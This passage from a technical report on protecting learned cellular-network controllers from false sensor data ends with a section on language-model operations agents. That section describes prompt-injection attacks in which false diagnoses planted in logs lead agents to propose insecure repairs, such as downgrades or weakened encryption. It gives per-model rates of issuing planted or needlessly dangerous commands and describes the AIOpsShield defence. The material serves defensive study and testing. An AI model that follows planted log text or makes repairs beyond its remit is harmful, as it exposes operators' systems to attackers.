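| Cell 5 | 30 | 110 |
| The shared link | 30 | 50 |

Any two of the meters determine both loads, but one alone doesn't, so the system stays observable after losing one sensor but not two. According to *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025), an attack on up to *k* sensors can't stay hidden if the system remains observable when any *k* sensors are removed. Adding a second, independent meter to each cell, for a total of five meters, would make it possible to correct one false reading.

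*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a system stays observable after losing any *q* sensors, its measurements are consistent with only a finite number of possible states. A controller may then find an action that is safe for all of them, even if it can't tell which is the true state. Without this property, some attacks leave infinitely many possible states.

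Fawzi and colleagues also showed that the number of false sensors an operator can tolerate is always less than half the total. For almost every choice of *A* and *C*, it is the highest whole number below half, which is three for a system with eight sensors. Waiting for more readings stops helping after as many time steps as there are unknown quantities. If some control law can stabilise the system despite the attacks, the state must also be recoverable, so better training can't make up for missing measurements.

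### Protected counters in a six-cell network

Al-Eryani applied the condition to a simulated ring of six cells, where load leaving one cell moves to its neighbours. Each cell has a load estimate derived from phones' reports, which an attacker with phones can distort. Some cells also have a counter that the base station computes itself, such as the share of radio capacity in use, which a phone can't forge. The table shows how many false measurements the network tolerates.

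| Protected counters | Counters alone determine all six loads? | False measurements tolerated, if counters can also be false | False measurements tolerated, if only phone-derived ones can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | Yes | 3 | 6 |

The third counter raises the number of false phone-derived measurements the system can tolerate from one to all six, because the counters can then determine every load by themselves. The operator can therefore discard everything derived from phones. A fourth counter adds no further protection against this attacker, though it could serve as a spare.

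Bi and Zhang proved the same rule for power grids, that protecting a set of meters secures the chosen quantities if and only if those meters alone determine them. Their calculation uses readings from a single moment, so it needs at least as many protected meters as quantities. Al-Eryani needs fewer counters than cells because each counter's successive readings also carry information about neighbouring cells, as in the row of three cells.

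The column that applies depends on the attacker. Ten false phones in cell 2 corrupt only that cell's phone-derived estimate, so they count as one false measurement. Someone who falsifies everything that cell 4 reports corrupts the cell's estimate and its counter, if it has one, so the third column applies. Three counters would be enough to tolerate those two false values. But an intruder in the base station can also change how the cell responds to commands, which the study doesn't cover.

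If a network does not meet the condition, a monitor that reads only those measurements cannot guarantee safety without sometimes interrupting a controller that is doing no harm.

An operator can sometimes meet the condition by asking for less information instead of buying counters. The ring with two counters tolerates two false measurements instead of one if the operator only needs to know whether one particular cell is overloaded, and three if it only needs to know the total load. Watching three cells brought no gain. Across 32 simulated layouts, watching only the total helped in 78 per cent of cases, but never when the cells formed a one-way chain. The six-cell operator can't watch only the total, because it can look normal while cell 4 is full.

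### Why placement has to be computed

The increase from one to six is partly due to poor placement. Two counters on opposite sides of the ring tolerated one false measurement of any kind, while two in adjacent cells tolerated two. Al-Eryani's placement program found that two well-placed counters are enough to determine all six loads. An operator who spread two counters out to cover the ring would have paid for an unnecessary third.

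Opposite counters fail, like the counter in the middle of the row, because symmetry lets changes on either side cancel out. Choosing adjacent counters isn't a general rule, because another layout may have different symmetries. Fawzi and colleagues show that a trusted local controller can also remove such blind spots by changing how the system reacts, with little loss of control performance.

The simplest way to check a layout is to remove every possible set of sensors in turn. Eight sensors have 256 subsets, but 30 have more than a billion. Mao and colleagues prove that checking the condition and recovering the state are both computationally hard in general, although they are easy for some systems. Al-Eryani avoids most of the computation by examining the patterns in which load can spread, and checked a 500-cell network in about three minutes. This method fails for some layouts, including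 the one-way chain.

Finding the cheapest placement is hard too, but approximate methods seem to do well. A method that adds the most useful counter at each step found the best answer in all five of Al-Eryani's test cases. In Bi and Zhang's 300-node grid, an approximate method took seconds where the exact one might have taken days. Bi and Zhang also warn that protecting meters in a random order can leave many quantities exposed until the work is nearly finished.

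Counters break, so the operator should repeat the calculation with each counter removed in turn. On a symmetric ring, counters in cells 1, 3 and 5 still determine all six loads if any one of them fails. With counters in cells 1, 2 and 4, losing the one in cell 2 leaves only cells 1 and 4, which are opposite each other and don't determine all six loads.

### Noise margins

Observability is a yes-or-no property, and it can hold in theory when it is useless in practice. In the row of three cells, the counter on cell 1 revealed cell 3's load through this calculation:

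load of cell 3 = 71 × first reading − 170 × second reading + 100 × third reading

Readings of 60, 62 and 63.5 give a result of 70. An error of 0.1 in the third reading changes that by 10 points, so ordinary rounding would make the result unusable.

The noise margin, *γ*, measures this weakness. It is the smallest change in the readings that a one-unit change in the state can cause, after the removal of whichever 2*q* sensors hurt most. For the row of three cells with no sensors removed, *γ* is only about 0.005. Al-Eryani considers a monitor that lets the learned controller run normally up to a load deviation *τ*<sub>0</sub> and switches to a fallback controller at a larger deviation *τ*. To avoid needless switching, the margin has to satisfy

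*γ* ≥ 2*v* / (*τ* − *τ*<sub>0</sub>)

where *v* is the combined size of the measurement noise over the period. The deviation is 0 at the target load and 1 at overload. In the example, *γ* is 0.913, *τ*<sub>0</sub> is 0.20 and *τ* is 0.30, so the noise can be at most 0.046.

This limit is strict. If the target is 80 per cent and overload is 100, the limit is 0.9 of a percentage point for all the readings combined. Each reading can be off by about 0.13 points if the error is spread evenly over six rounds of eight readings. An operator with noisier counters would have to leave a wider gap between *τ*<sub>0</sub> and *τ*, or accept more interruptions.

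Testing without a margin can also make a network look safer than it is. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the simulated ring with two counters. The model was wrong by only about 0.14 per cent, but the number of false measurements it appeared to tolerate rose from one to three. The small errors had broken the ring's exact symmetry, so a yes-or-no test no longer detected the ring's real blind spots. Fawzi and colleagues' result also predicts three for almost any model with eight sensors. When Al-Eryani counted only margins above 0.001, the number returned to one.

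A supplier that claims its controller tolerates three false measurements should state the smallest margin it accepted. Without that figure, a buyer can't rule out that the apparent tolerance comes from errors in the supplier's model.

Noise also limits the accuracy of the recovered loads. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) shows that the guaranteed accuracy can be no better than it would be without the most informative sensors, because an attacker could blank out their readings.

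### A procedure for the operator

The six-cell operator could work through these steps before choosing where to add protection:

1. Choose an attacker from the list of inputs and writers, and mark every measurement that this attacker can alter. Their number is *q*.
2. Decide which quantities the controller or its monitor must know, such as whether any of the six cells is overloaded.
3. Build a model of how load moves between the cells, using records that the attacker couldn't have written.
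4. Check whether the protected measurements determine those quantities by themselves. If they do, the number of other false measurements doesn't matter.
5. If they don't, remove every set of up to 2*q* alterable measurements in turn and check whether the rest still determine the quantities.
6. Calculate the margin for the worst case, and compare it with noise measured on the live network.
7. If the network fails, let a program choose the next counter to protect, and repeat from step 4.
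8. Repeat the whole calculation for each attacker, for the failure of each protected counter, and whenever cells join or leave the network.

The last step matters for networks that switch off cells at night to save power, because a set of counters that works with all six cells may not work when only four are on.

### Limits of the calculation

The equations assume that effects are proportional to their causes, which isn't true of a crowded cell that starts to refuse calls. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends similar conditions to systems where this assumption fails. Its safety guarantee holds with enough redundancy, but with less it depends on a safe action always existing, which is hard to check in advance.

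The six-cell results come from a small simulated ring, while a real network has irregular neighbours and changing traffic. The jump at three counters illustrates how a threshold works, but the threshold may differ there.

Most of this theory also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic when taking over a sensor is slow compared with the calculation. Phones, however, can move from one cell to the next. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as well established when there is time to analyse a series of readings. Methods that use only the current readings are still being researched, and noise, nonlinear systems and attacks that vary over time remain open problems for them. Even a constant false offset can be hard to find, because it may look the same as a constant real load.

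State recovery also takes time. Six readings, taken one a second, give the loads as they were five seconds earlier, so the operator has to project them forward. Al-Eryani's recovery method tries every possible set of false sensors, which is too slow for a near-real-time controller. The calculation is much simpler if the protected counters are sufficient by themselves, which is another reason to choose them that way.

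An attacker can partly control some measurements, such as an average that the base station computes correctly from reports the attacker chose. For these, Al-Eryani replaces the count of false measurements with a limit on how far an attacker can shift each one. The simulated network tolerated a shift of up to 0.13 in every phone-derived measurement at once, which is 2.6 percentage points if the target is 80 per cent and overload is 100 per cent.

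Protected counters correctly measure any real traffic that an attacker creates, but accurate measurements may not be enough to control the load. In another of Al-Eryani's simulations, an attacker's devices added genuine sessions to one cell. The network stayed within its safe limits with two extra sessions per period but not with five. The monitor received accurate load measurements throughout and correctly switched to the fallback controller, but the fallback couldn't remove load fast enough.

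## Limiting the controller's actions and falling back safely

Some false measurements will get past every check, and an attacker can also manipulate the controller by creating real load, which the sensors report accurately. The operator can still limit the damage by restricting the controller's actions, regardless of its inputs.

### Limits on the size and rate of changes

The simplest restriction is a fixed limit on the controller's commands. Orca, a learned controller for internet traffic, has one built in. It adjusts the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit at once. TCP Cubic, a standard hand-written algorithm, proposes a window, and Orca's neural network scales it. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, give the formula:

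window = 2<sup>2*a*</sup> × Cubic's window

The neural network's output *a* lies between −1 and 1, so the final window is between a quarter and four times Cubic's. In one test, Orca stayed within this limit but kept cutting Cubic's proposed window from above 100 to below 50, which left much of the link unused for a long time. Limiting each step doesn't stop a controller from repeating a bad one, so the operator also needs to limit how quickly the steps can add up.

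Suppose the six cells have 100 phones each, and cell 4 is at 90 per cent load while its telemetry shows 30. If the controller can move *r* phones a second, the most it can wrongly send to cell 4 in *t* seconds is

*M* = min(*P*, *rt*)

where *P* is the number of phones in the other cells, here 500. At the prototype's rate of five to eight phones a second, the controller could make 3,000 to 4,800 moves in ten minutes. It would run out of phones long before that, after 63 to 100 seconds.

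Now suppose the operator requires at least five seconds between moves. The controller can then misplace at most 120 phones in ten minutes. But each phone adds about 0.9 points to cell 4's load, so about 11 are enough to fill it. The spacing rule therefore only delays the overload. To prevent it, the operator could also limit each cell to ten arrivals in any ten minutes, unless a protected counter confirms that the cell has room.

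| Limit | Most phones wrongly sent to cell 4 in ten minutes | Time until they fill the cell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | About 2 seconds |
| Five seconds between moves | 120 | About 55 seconds |
| Five seconds between moves, and ten arrivals per cell | 10 | They don't fill it |

The wording of such a limit matters because "twelve moves a minute" also allows 120 in ten minutes, but would let the controller make the first 12 within about two seconds and fill the cell almost at once.

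The limits should apply only to handovers that balance load. A phone leaving a cell's coverage needs an immediate handover, which the base station can decide on using its ordinary signal rule. Fake phones could exploit this exception, but each could trigger only its own handover.

A separate program should enforce the limits, and every command has to pass through it. This program counts commands and doesn't read telemetry, so false measurements can't make its count wrong.

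### Rules that block actions

Some actions are dangerous enough to forbid, such as switching off the only cell that covers an area. A rule like this works even if all the telemetry is false. A rule against sending phones to a cell above 80 per cent load is weaker, because it fails if an attacker makes the cell's load look like 30 per cent.

Engineers can't think of every rule in advance, so Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, derived rules from a controller's own failures. Their system, ReGuard, searches for network conditions *e* that maximise the controller's regret:

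regret(*e*) = score of the best available alternative under *e* − score of the controller under *e*

ReGuard compares the controller with established hand-written algorithms. It subtracts the controller's score from theirs to distinguish bad decisions from conditions in which nothing would have worked. It then compares the two sets of decisions to find recurring mistakes. One controller, for example, kept sending small computing jobs to slow servers while fast ones sat idle. ReGuard turns these mistakes into rules that override the controller only in similar situations.

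Hè and colleagues tested ReGuard on learned controllers for video streaming, congestion control and load balancing. ReGuard found conditions in which the controllers performed 43 to 64 per cent worse than the best alternative, and its rules closed 79 to 85 per cent of that gap without harming normal performance. Retraining was less successful. The researchers retrained the congestion controller on difficult conditions, including one in which its throughput had been 94 per cent lower than an established algorithm's. The controller improved in that condition but still did not match the algorithm, and it got worse at a task it had handled well.

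The tests used harsh network conditions but not false telemetry, and the rules use the same observations as the controller. An attacker who hides an overload from the controller may therefore also keep the relevant rule from applying. ReGuard's search would be a good way to find rules for the six-cell network, but the finished rules should use protected counters wherever possible.

In their review *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) propose a separate layer between the controllers and the network that can accept, modify, delay or reject each command, or reverse one already carried out. In their example, an energy-saving controller tries to switch off a radio carrier just as another controller forecasts a rise in traffic. The layer lowers the carrier's power instead, which saves some energy and keeps the capacity available.

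### Trials on a simulated copy of the network

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a network that the operator keeps up to date with live measurements. The operator can try a command on the twin before carrying it out. Belter and Głąbowski point out that a twin predicts an action's likely effects but doesn't determine whether the action should go ahead.

False telemetry makes this weakness worse because it can corrupt the twin as well. If cell 4's reported load is 30 per cent but its true load is 90, the twin will predict that 20 more phones would bring the load to 48 per cent, when they would actually bring it to 108. The trial would approve the move because the twin and the controller both rely on the same false load figure.

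The operator can reduce this risk by updating the twin from protected counters. If those counters don't fully determine the loads, the operator can run the trial once for each set of loads consistent with the measurements and approve the move only if it is safe in all of them. This takes longer and will sometimes block a harmless move.

Trials are more useful before a controller goes live, when the tester has time to run thousands of them and knows the true state of the simulated network.

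### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

In a staged rollout, a new controller gains authority in steps. It might first run alongside the old one without sending commands, as CrossCheck did for four weeks. The operator could then let it control two cells, then four, then all six, comparing its results with the old controller's at each stage.

If the new controller improves cell 4 by pushing phones into cell 5, comparing the two cells will make the controller look better than it is, so the operator should assess the whole area. The number of decisions in a trial can also give false confidence, since one week contains about 600,000 decisions but only five weekday evenings. A trial may also miss a planted backdoor, because the attacker can wait until the rollout is complete before using it.

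If a stage goes badly, automatic rollback restores the earlier settings. Belter and Głąbowski's layer would need to record the previous state and a way to reverse each action. They recommend determining whether each action is reversible before taking it, and preparing a compensating action if it isn't. For example, it is easy to raise a cell's power back to its old level, but nobody can restore a dropped emergency call.

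Rolling back phone moves is harder than restoring a setting. By the time the system detects a problem, some phones will have left the area and others will have arrived, so sending every phone back to its old cell could create a new overload. It's safer to restore the old controller and let it place phones according to current loads. A protected measurement should trigger the rollback, because otherwise an attacker could block a necessary rollback or cause an unnecessary one.

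### The fallback controller and its origin in Simplex

Limits and rollback restrict individual changes. If the learned controller keeps making bad ones, something else has to run the network.

The usual design for a safe fallback is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. It pairs a high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can. A monitor lets the high-performance controller run until safety is in doubt, then switches to the simple one. The standard example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

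Belter and Głąbowski describe two later versions of Simplex. Neural Simplex uses a neural network as the high-performance controller. Distributed Simplex gives each of several interacting machines its own monitor, and the local guarantees together ensure that the whole system is safe. Belter and Głąbowski consider networks harder to protect than a single vehicle because many controllers with different goals and speeds act on the same equipment.

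The fallback controller for the six cells must be able to return the network to safe limits from any condition in which it might take over. Freezing the network isn't enough, because that would leave misplaced phones in an overloaded cell. The fallback must also run if the learned controller's software crashes, and it should use only protected measurements. A simple design could read the cells' counters, move phones out of any cell above 95 per cent, and slow downloads there if the neighbouring cells are full. It should be exempt from the limit of one move every five seconds, because it may have to remove load much faster.

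### When the fallback has to take over

A fallback that starts when a cell is already overloaded has started too late. The load keeps rising while the monitor takes a measurement and switches controllers, so the switch has to happen at or below

*L*<sub>switch</sub> = *L*<sub>max</sub> − *gD*

Here *L*<sub>max</sub> is the highest safe load, *g* is the fastest rate at which the load can rise, and *D* is the delay before the fallback takes effect.

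Suppose *L*<sub>max</sub> is 100 per cent and *D* is two seconds. A controller acting on manipulated inputs that moves eight phones a second adds 7.2 points a second, and customers' own traffic adds another point a second during a surge. The fallback must therefore take over at 100 − 2 × 8.2 = 83.6 per cent, which is so close to the 80 per cent target that ordinary fluctuations would keep triggering it. If the controller can make only one move every five seconds, at most one phone arrives during the delay, and the fallback need not take over until about 97 per cent. Limiting the controller's actions therefore also reduces unnecessary switching. These figures assume exact measurements, and noise would require a wider margin.

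Recovery can become impossible even if the fallback acts quickly, because a deceived controller that fills cell 4 and then its neighbours leaves no nearby cell with room for the extra phones. The monitor therefore has to track the spare capacity around a cell as well as the cell's own load.

A margin also can't cover every attack. The 40 phones that start large downloads together in cell 4 add 30 points almost at once. To leave room for that, the fallback would have to take over at 70 per cent, below the normal target, so it would run every busy evening. The cell needs its own limit on new traffic to handle such a jump.

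### How long the checks may take

Every check before a command uses part of the controller's cycle. Belter and Głąbowski express the limit as

*T*<sub>decision</sub> + *T*<sub>assurance</sub> + *T*<sub>enforcement</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>control</sub>

Here *T*<sub>control</sub> is the length of the whole cycle. They give no measured times for their own design and say experiments will have to establish them, but figures from other studies allow a rough estimate for the six cells.

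The cycle lasts one second. A decision takes a few milliseconds if the controller is about as large as the KPM model that Chiejina and colleagues timed. Carrying out one move takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, so five moves could use the whole second and leave no time for checks. Limiting the controller to at most one move per cycle leaves about 0.8 seconds, which is enough time to run the xApp that detects false KPMs but not to get a result from CrossCheck.

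Belter and Głąbowski suggest running only the quick, essential checks before a command and doing slower analysis in parallel to inform later decisions. Checking for conflicts between controllers can be slow, because *N* controllers form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten controllers form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, though a check can skip pairs that share no resources.

An approval can also become outdated. Moving a phone to cell 3 may be safe when the check begins but unsafe half a second later because another application has switched off part of the cell's capacity. The monitor therefore has to recheck the conditions an approval depended on, or cancel the approval if they change.

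If time runs out during a conflict, Belter and Głąbowski's default is to reject the lower-priority command and let the higher-priority one proceed. This is sensible when the controllers' inputs are genuine, but it would benefit an attacker who can falsify a high-priority controller's input. For load balancing, where waiting a second does little harm, it's safer to reject any command that hasn't passed its checks.

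### Proving properties of a small neural controller

The program that enforces a limit can be short enough for an engineer to check by hand. Engineers can't check a neural network this way, but formal verification can sometimes prove that it follows a stated rule for every input in a given range. A solver treats the neural network as a set of equations and searches for an input that breaks the rule. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. This method suits network controllers because they are often small and take a few meaningful numbers as input instead of images.

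In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) used a solver to check Aurora, a learned congestion controller that raises or lowers a computer's sending rate. The solver found a case in which Aurora kept its rate unchanged instead of slowing down, even though at least half of all packets were lost while delays stayed within 1 per cent of the minimum. In another case, Aurora kept reducing its rate to the minimum although conditions were excellent. Engineers can retrain the controller on such cases or write rules that override it when they occur.

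Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, proved more general properties of a version of Aurora with nine inputs. The inputs were three measurements from each of the last three steps: the delay relative to its minimum, the share of packets acknowledged, and whether the delay was rising. The main property was that changing every input by up to 0.01 could never turn a clear increase in sending rate into a clear decrease, or the reverse. "Clear" meant an average output at least 0.25 above or below zero, so the proof does not rule out smaller reversals.

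All three solvers they used proved this for the middle 70 per cent of each input's range. They also proved that Aurora wouldn't switch from a clear increase to a clear decrease just because slightly more packets were acknowledged or delays became slightly shorter. Over the full ranges, one solver found violations of all three properties, while the other two ran out of time.

Restricting each of the nine inputs to the middle 70 per cent of its range leaves only 0.7<sup>9</sup>, or about 4 per cent, of the possible combinations by volume. Ordinary traffic may fall mostly within that part, but an attacker can choose inputs outside it. The proof also permits a change of only 0.01. Like a certified bound, it therefore gives much more assurance against measurement noise than against a determined attacker.

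A failed proof can be more useful than a successful one because it can expose a condition that an operator might not think to test. Zangooei and colleagues studied a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of customers. They found that when the network was lightly loaded, an input change of just 0.001 raised one group's allocation from 3 of 30 units to 29. A limit of five units per step, for example, would have contained the jump.

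Model size affects what a solver can prove. In a video-streaming controller, cutting the parameters from about 103,000 to 27,000 left performance almost unchanged and reduced the number of questions the solver could not answer by about 45 per cent. An operator that wants proofs should therefore ask for the smallest model that performs well enough.

These proofs by Zangooei and colleagues cover one decision at a time, but the six-cell controller makes 600 decisions in ten minutes. To cover a sequence, the solver has to consider a copy of the neural network for every step, and the worst-case difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps. When Eliyahu and colleagues checked whether Aurora could fail to slow down over repeated steps of heavy packet loss, the solver took seconds for up to three steps and hours for seven or eight. At nine steps, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

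Yang and colleagues instead rewarded a controller during training for getting closer to provably following a rule. The rule was that their version of Orca should not enlarge its window after consistently long delays or shrink it after consistently short ones. At each step of a test, they divided the relevant range of delays into 50 parts and checked whether the rule provably held in all of them. It did in 50 to 66 per cent of steps for long delays and 62 to 71 per cent for short ones. For ordinary Orca, the shares were about a sixth to a half as high. The check assumed that every measurement except delay was accurate.

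An operator could hand control to Cubic whenever the proof fails, but this would happen in roughly a third to half of all steps. For the six cells, it seems more practical to verify the limits and the fallback thoroughly and use solvers mainly to find the learned controller's worst mistakes.

### What the protections cost

Limits also slow down good decisions. If a concert ends and 60 phones need to leave cell 4, an unrestricted controller can move them in 8 to 12 seconds. With five seconds between moves, the same moves take five minutes. The operator can set the interval using records of past crowds, or allow faster moves when protected counters confirm that the crowd is real and a neighboring cell has room.

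Running on the fallback also reduces performance. If it performed like the simple rule in the simulation by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the worst-served phones would lose about a third of their data rate while it ran.

An attacker may try to keep the fallback running. If the fallback stays in control for ten minutes after each alarm, one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, is enough to disable the learned controller permanently. The detector that produces 5,184 false alarms a day in the six-cell network would disable it without any attacker. Requiring two flagged records in a row would make accidental switching much rarer, but a fake phone can easily send two suspicious reports.

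For this reason, the system should ignore a phone that sends a suspicious report, and only protected measurements should trigger the fallback. The operator can also limit the fallback to the affected cell and its neighbours, so that the learned controller keeps running elsewhere. Returning control sooner would reduce the loss from each alarm, but it could let a real attack resume and make phones switch back and forth. These measures do not stop an attacker who triggers the fallback with real downloads. The best protection against that attacker is a fallback that works well enough that triggering it achieves little.

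The fallback also has to be strong enough for the load. Suppose cell 4 is at 80 per cent when the 40 phones begin their downloads and take demand to 110 per cent. If cells 3 and 5 have room for only four more phones each, moving eight phones out lowers demand only to about 103 per cent. The fallback then has to slow downloads or refuse new connections, which will affect some genuine customers. Al-Eryani's fallback failed in a similar way.

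An operator can look for this weakness by running the fallback alone in the simulator, starting from the worst loads at which it might take over. A supervised trial on an ordinary busy evening would then show whether it also works with real phones.

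## Securing language-model agents that read network logs

The six-cell controller reads numbers, and its only action is to move phones. An operations agent is a language-model system that reads logs and alarms, diagnoses faults and may carry out repairs. Range checks and rate limits are harder to apply to an operations agent, because a sentence has no numeric range to check and the agent may have hundreds of possible repairs to choose from.

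### What the agent reads and what it can do

Suppose the software that runs cell 4 keeps crashing. The agent requests logs and measurements, consults manuals, tests possible causes, then diagnoses the problem and chooses a repair. It might restart a program, install an older version or change a setting.

Outsiders write some of the text in the logs that an agent reads. A failed login can add the username someone typed, and a request for a missing web page can add the requested address. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) also lists file names and the user-agent strings that browsers send to identify themselves. A logging system should record these strings accurately, but the paper argues that designers should treat any log a language model reads as untrusted input. The model receives both its operator's instructions and the log as text, and it may follow text in the log as if it were an instruction.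 Planting text in a model's input to exploit this is called prompt injection.

A false explanation in a log could also do more damage than a false load figure. It could lead an agent to install software with a known security hole, which would give the attacker a way into the operator's systems. A false load figure can crowd phones into cell 4, but a limit on arrivals contains the crowding.

### The "AI Oops" experiments

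*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) measures how often this works. “AIOps” is the industry's name for AI in IT operations.

The team attacked two agents, ReAct and Flash, from AIOpsLab, a standard set of tests. Each agent ran on two OpenAI models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. The agents managed three web applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system.

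The attacker could use only the applications' public interfaces and knew nothing about the agent or its model. The attacker sent requests that caused errors and put text into the applications' logs and traces (records of a request's path through the system). The text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and suggested a repair. The errors also set off an alert, which started the agent's investigation.

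Pasquini and colleagues tried to induce three kinds of harmful repair:

- adding an untrusted source of software, from which the attacker could install anything
- replacing a program with an older version that has a known security hole
- weakening a security setting, for example by removing encryption from the checks that services run on one another.

There were 36 combinations of application, agent, model and repair, and the team ran each one five times. The agent chose the attacker's repair in about 90 per cent of the 180 runs. The rate was 96 per cent with GPT-4o and 84 per cent with GPT-4.1. The strongest set-up, Flash with GPT-4.1, still failed in 82.2 per cent of its runs, or 37 out of 45. (The study also counts 20 unsuccessful attacks, which would make the overall rate 89 per cent. Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, give 89.2.)

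An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the harmful repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. Another language model judged whether the agent's proposal matched that repair, and the team found no errors in the 20 judgements it checked by hand. The figures therefore measure how often an agent reached the wrong conclusion, and a separate check could still have stopped the repair.

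The team's cruder attacks, which used ten well-known phrases for overriding a model's instructions, all failed, and the agent recognised an attack in 53.6 per cent of runs. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in simulated office tasks, where planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7 per cent of the time and planted false data up to 50 per cent. Developers have trained models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, but false data needn't contain any instructions. This may also be why products that scan for prompt injection mostly missed the false diagnoses. Of the three that Pasquini and colleagues tried, two flagged none of them and the third flagged 15 per cent.

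The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and added it to its report. An engineer reviewing that report would see accurate internal details next to a false cause.

The attack succeeded in 97 per cent of runs on the social network, 92 per cent on the shop and 82 per cent on the booking system. The booking system recorded outsiders' text only inside web addresses, so logging less free text seems to help, but not nearly enough. Turning off alerts wouldn't solve the problem either, because the attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs when Flash with GPT-4.1 inspected the applications on a schedule, without any alert.

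### Tests on newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, several of them newer than GPT-4.1. Shah planted commands in 32 cloud logs and error reports and gave each model five attempts at each. The models could issue any command, but the test software intercepted each one before it ran. The table shows how often each model issued the planted command or any dangerous command.

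| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, with nothing planted | Planted command, when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
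| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one, so much of its risk came from being too ready to make repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but planted text seems to have affected it, since it issued other dangerous commands only when such text was present. It also identified the planted text as an attack in 71.9 per cent of trials, so recognising an attack doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

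GPT-4o's rate in Shah's study is much lower than the 96 per cent in "AI Oops", but the two aren't comparable. "AI Oops" tailored the false text to each application and counted proposed repairs, while Shah counted only exact copies of a planted command.

Even a low rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

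*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If attempts were independent, ten attempts at Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 8.8 per cent would give the attacker a 60 per cent chance of at least one success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no successful attacks in 160 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3 per cent. At that rate, 30 attempts would give about an even chance. Real attempts probably aren't independent, because a model that rejects a text once is likely to reject it again, so repetition may help the attacker less than calculated here.

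The most encouraging results are in the last column, where telling the models to report their findings without repairing anything cut the rate to below 2 per cent for seven of the eight. Llama still issued the planted command in 30 per cent of trials, so an operator shouldn't rely on the instruction alone. Removing the agent's ability to run commands prevents this with any model.

Results like these quickly become outdated. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which tested a language model that analyses security logs, recommends repeating such tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

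### Removing outsiders' text with AIOpsShield

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. It relies on the regularity of logs, since a program produces a limited number of message types and the parts that vary usually appear in predictable places.

Before the agent goes live, AIOpsShield sends a harmless marker word to every input it can find in the application, then searches the telemetry for that word. Each entry that contains the marker reveals a place where outsiders can write. A language model drafts a pattern to recognise entries of that type, and a program tests it.

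During operation, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text in matching entries with a label. If someone tries to log in under an unknown name, the agent might see "User#12" instead of what the person typed. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that the same name failed to log in 50 times. Engineers can still read the original log.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns. None of the earlier attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield running. To measure its effect on normal work, the team gave Flash 12 tasks involving genuine faults and ran each three times. Flash completed 18 of the 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it.

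Both tests somewhat favoured AIOpsShield. It looked for vulnerable inputs with the same software that the attack used, so it probably covered the inputs the attack could reach. Flash failed every run of five tasks even without AIOpsShield, so those tasks couldn't show whether AIOpsShield made its performance worse. The 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and neither depends on what an outsider typed. If one malformed request were crashing cell 4's software, the text that AIOpsShield removes might be the main clue.

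AIOpsShield can fail if the setup misses an input or if a log entry has no regular structure. A software update may add new message types, so the operator should repeat the setup after each update. It also doesn't protect against a tampered tool or a compromised supplier. Because AIOpsShield doesn't change error counts, an outsider could still cause hundreds of real errors and perhaps lead an agent to try to repair a healthy server.

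Some agents need the text that AIOpsShield would remove. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent, for example, searches pages written by strangers for upcoming events. An operator could have a separate program extract only a date, a place and an attendance figure within set limits. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each defence, offers some support for this approach. The defences that resisted these attacks best restricted where the values in an agent's commands could come from, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

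### Approval records and narrow permissions

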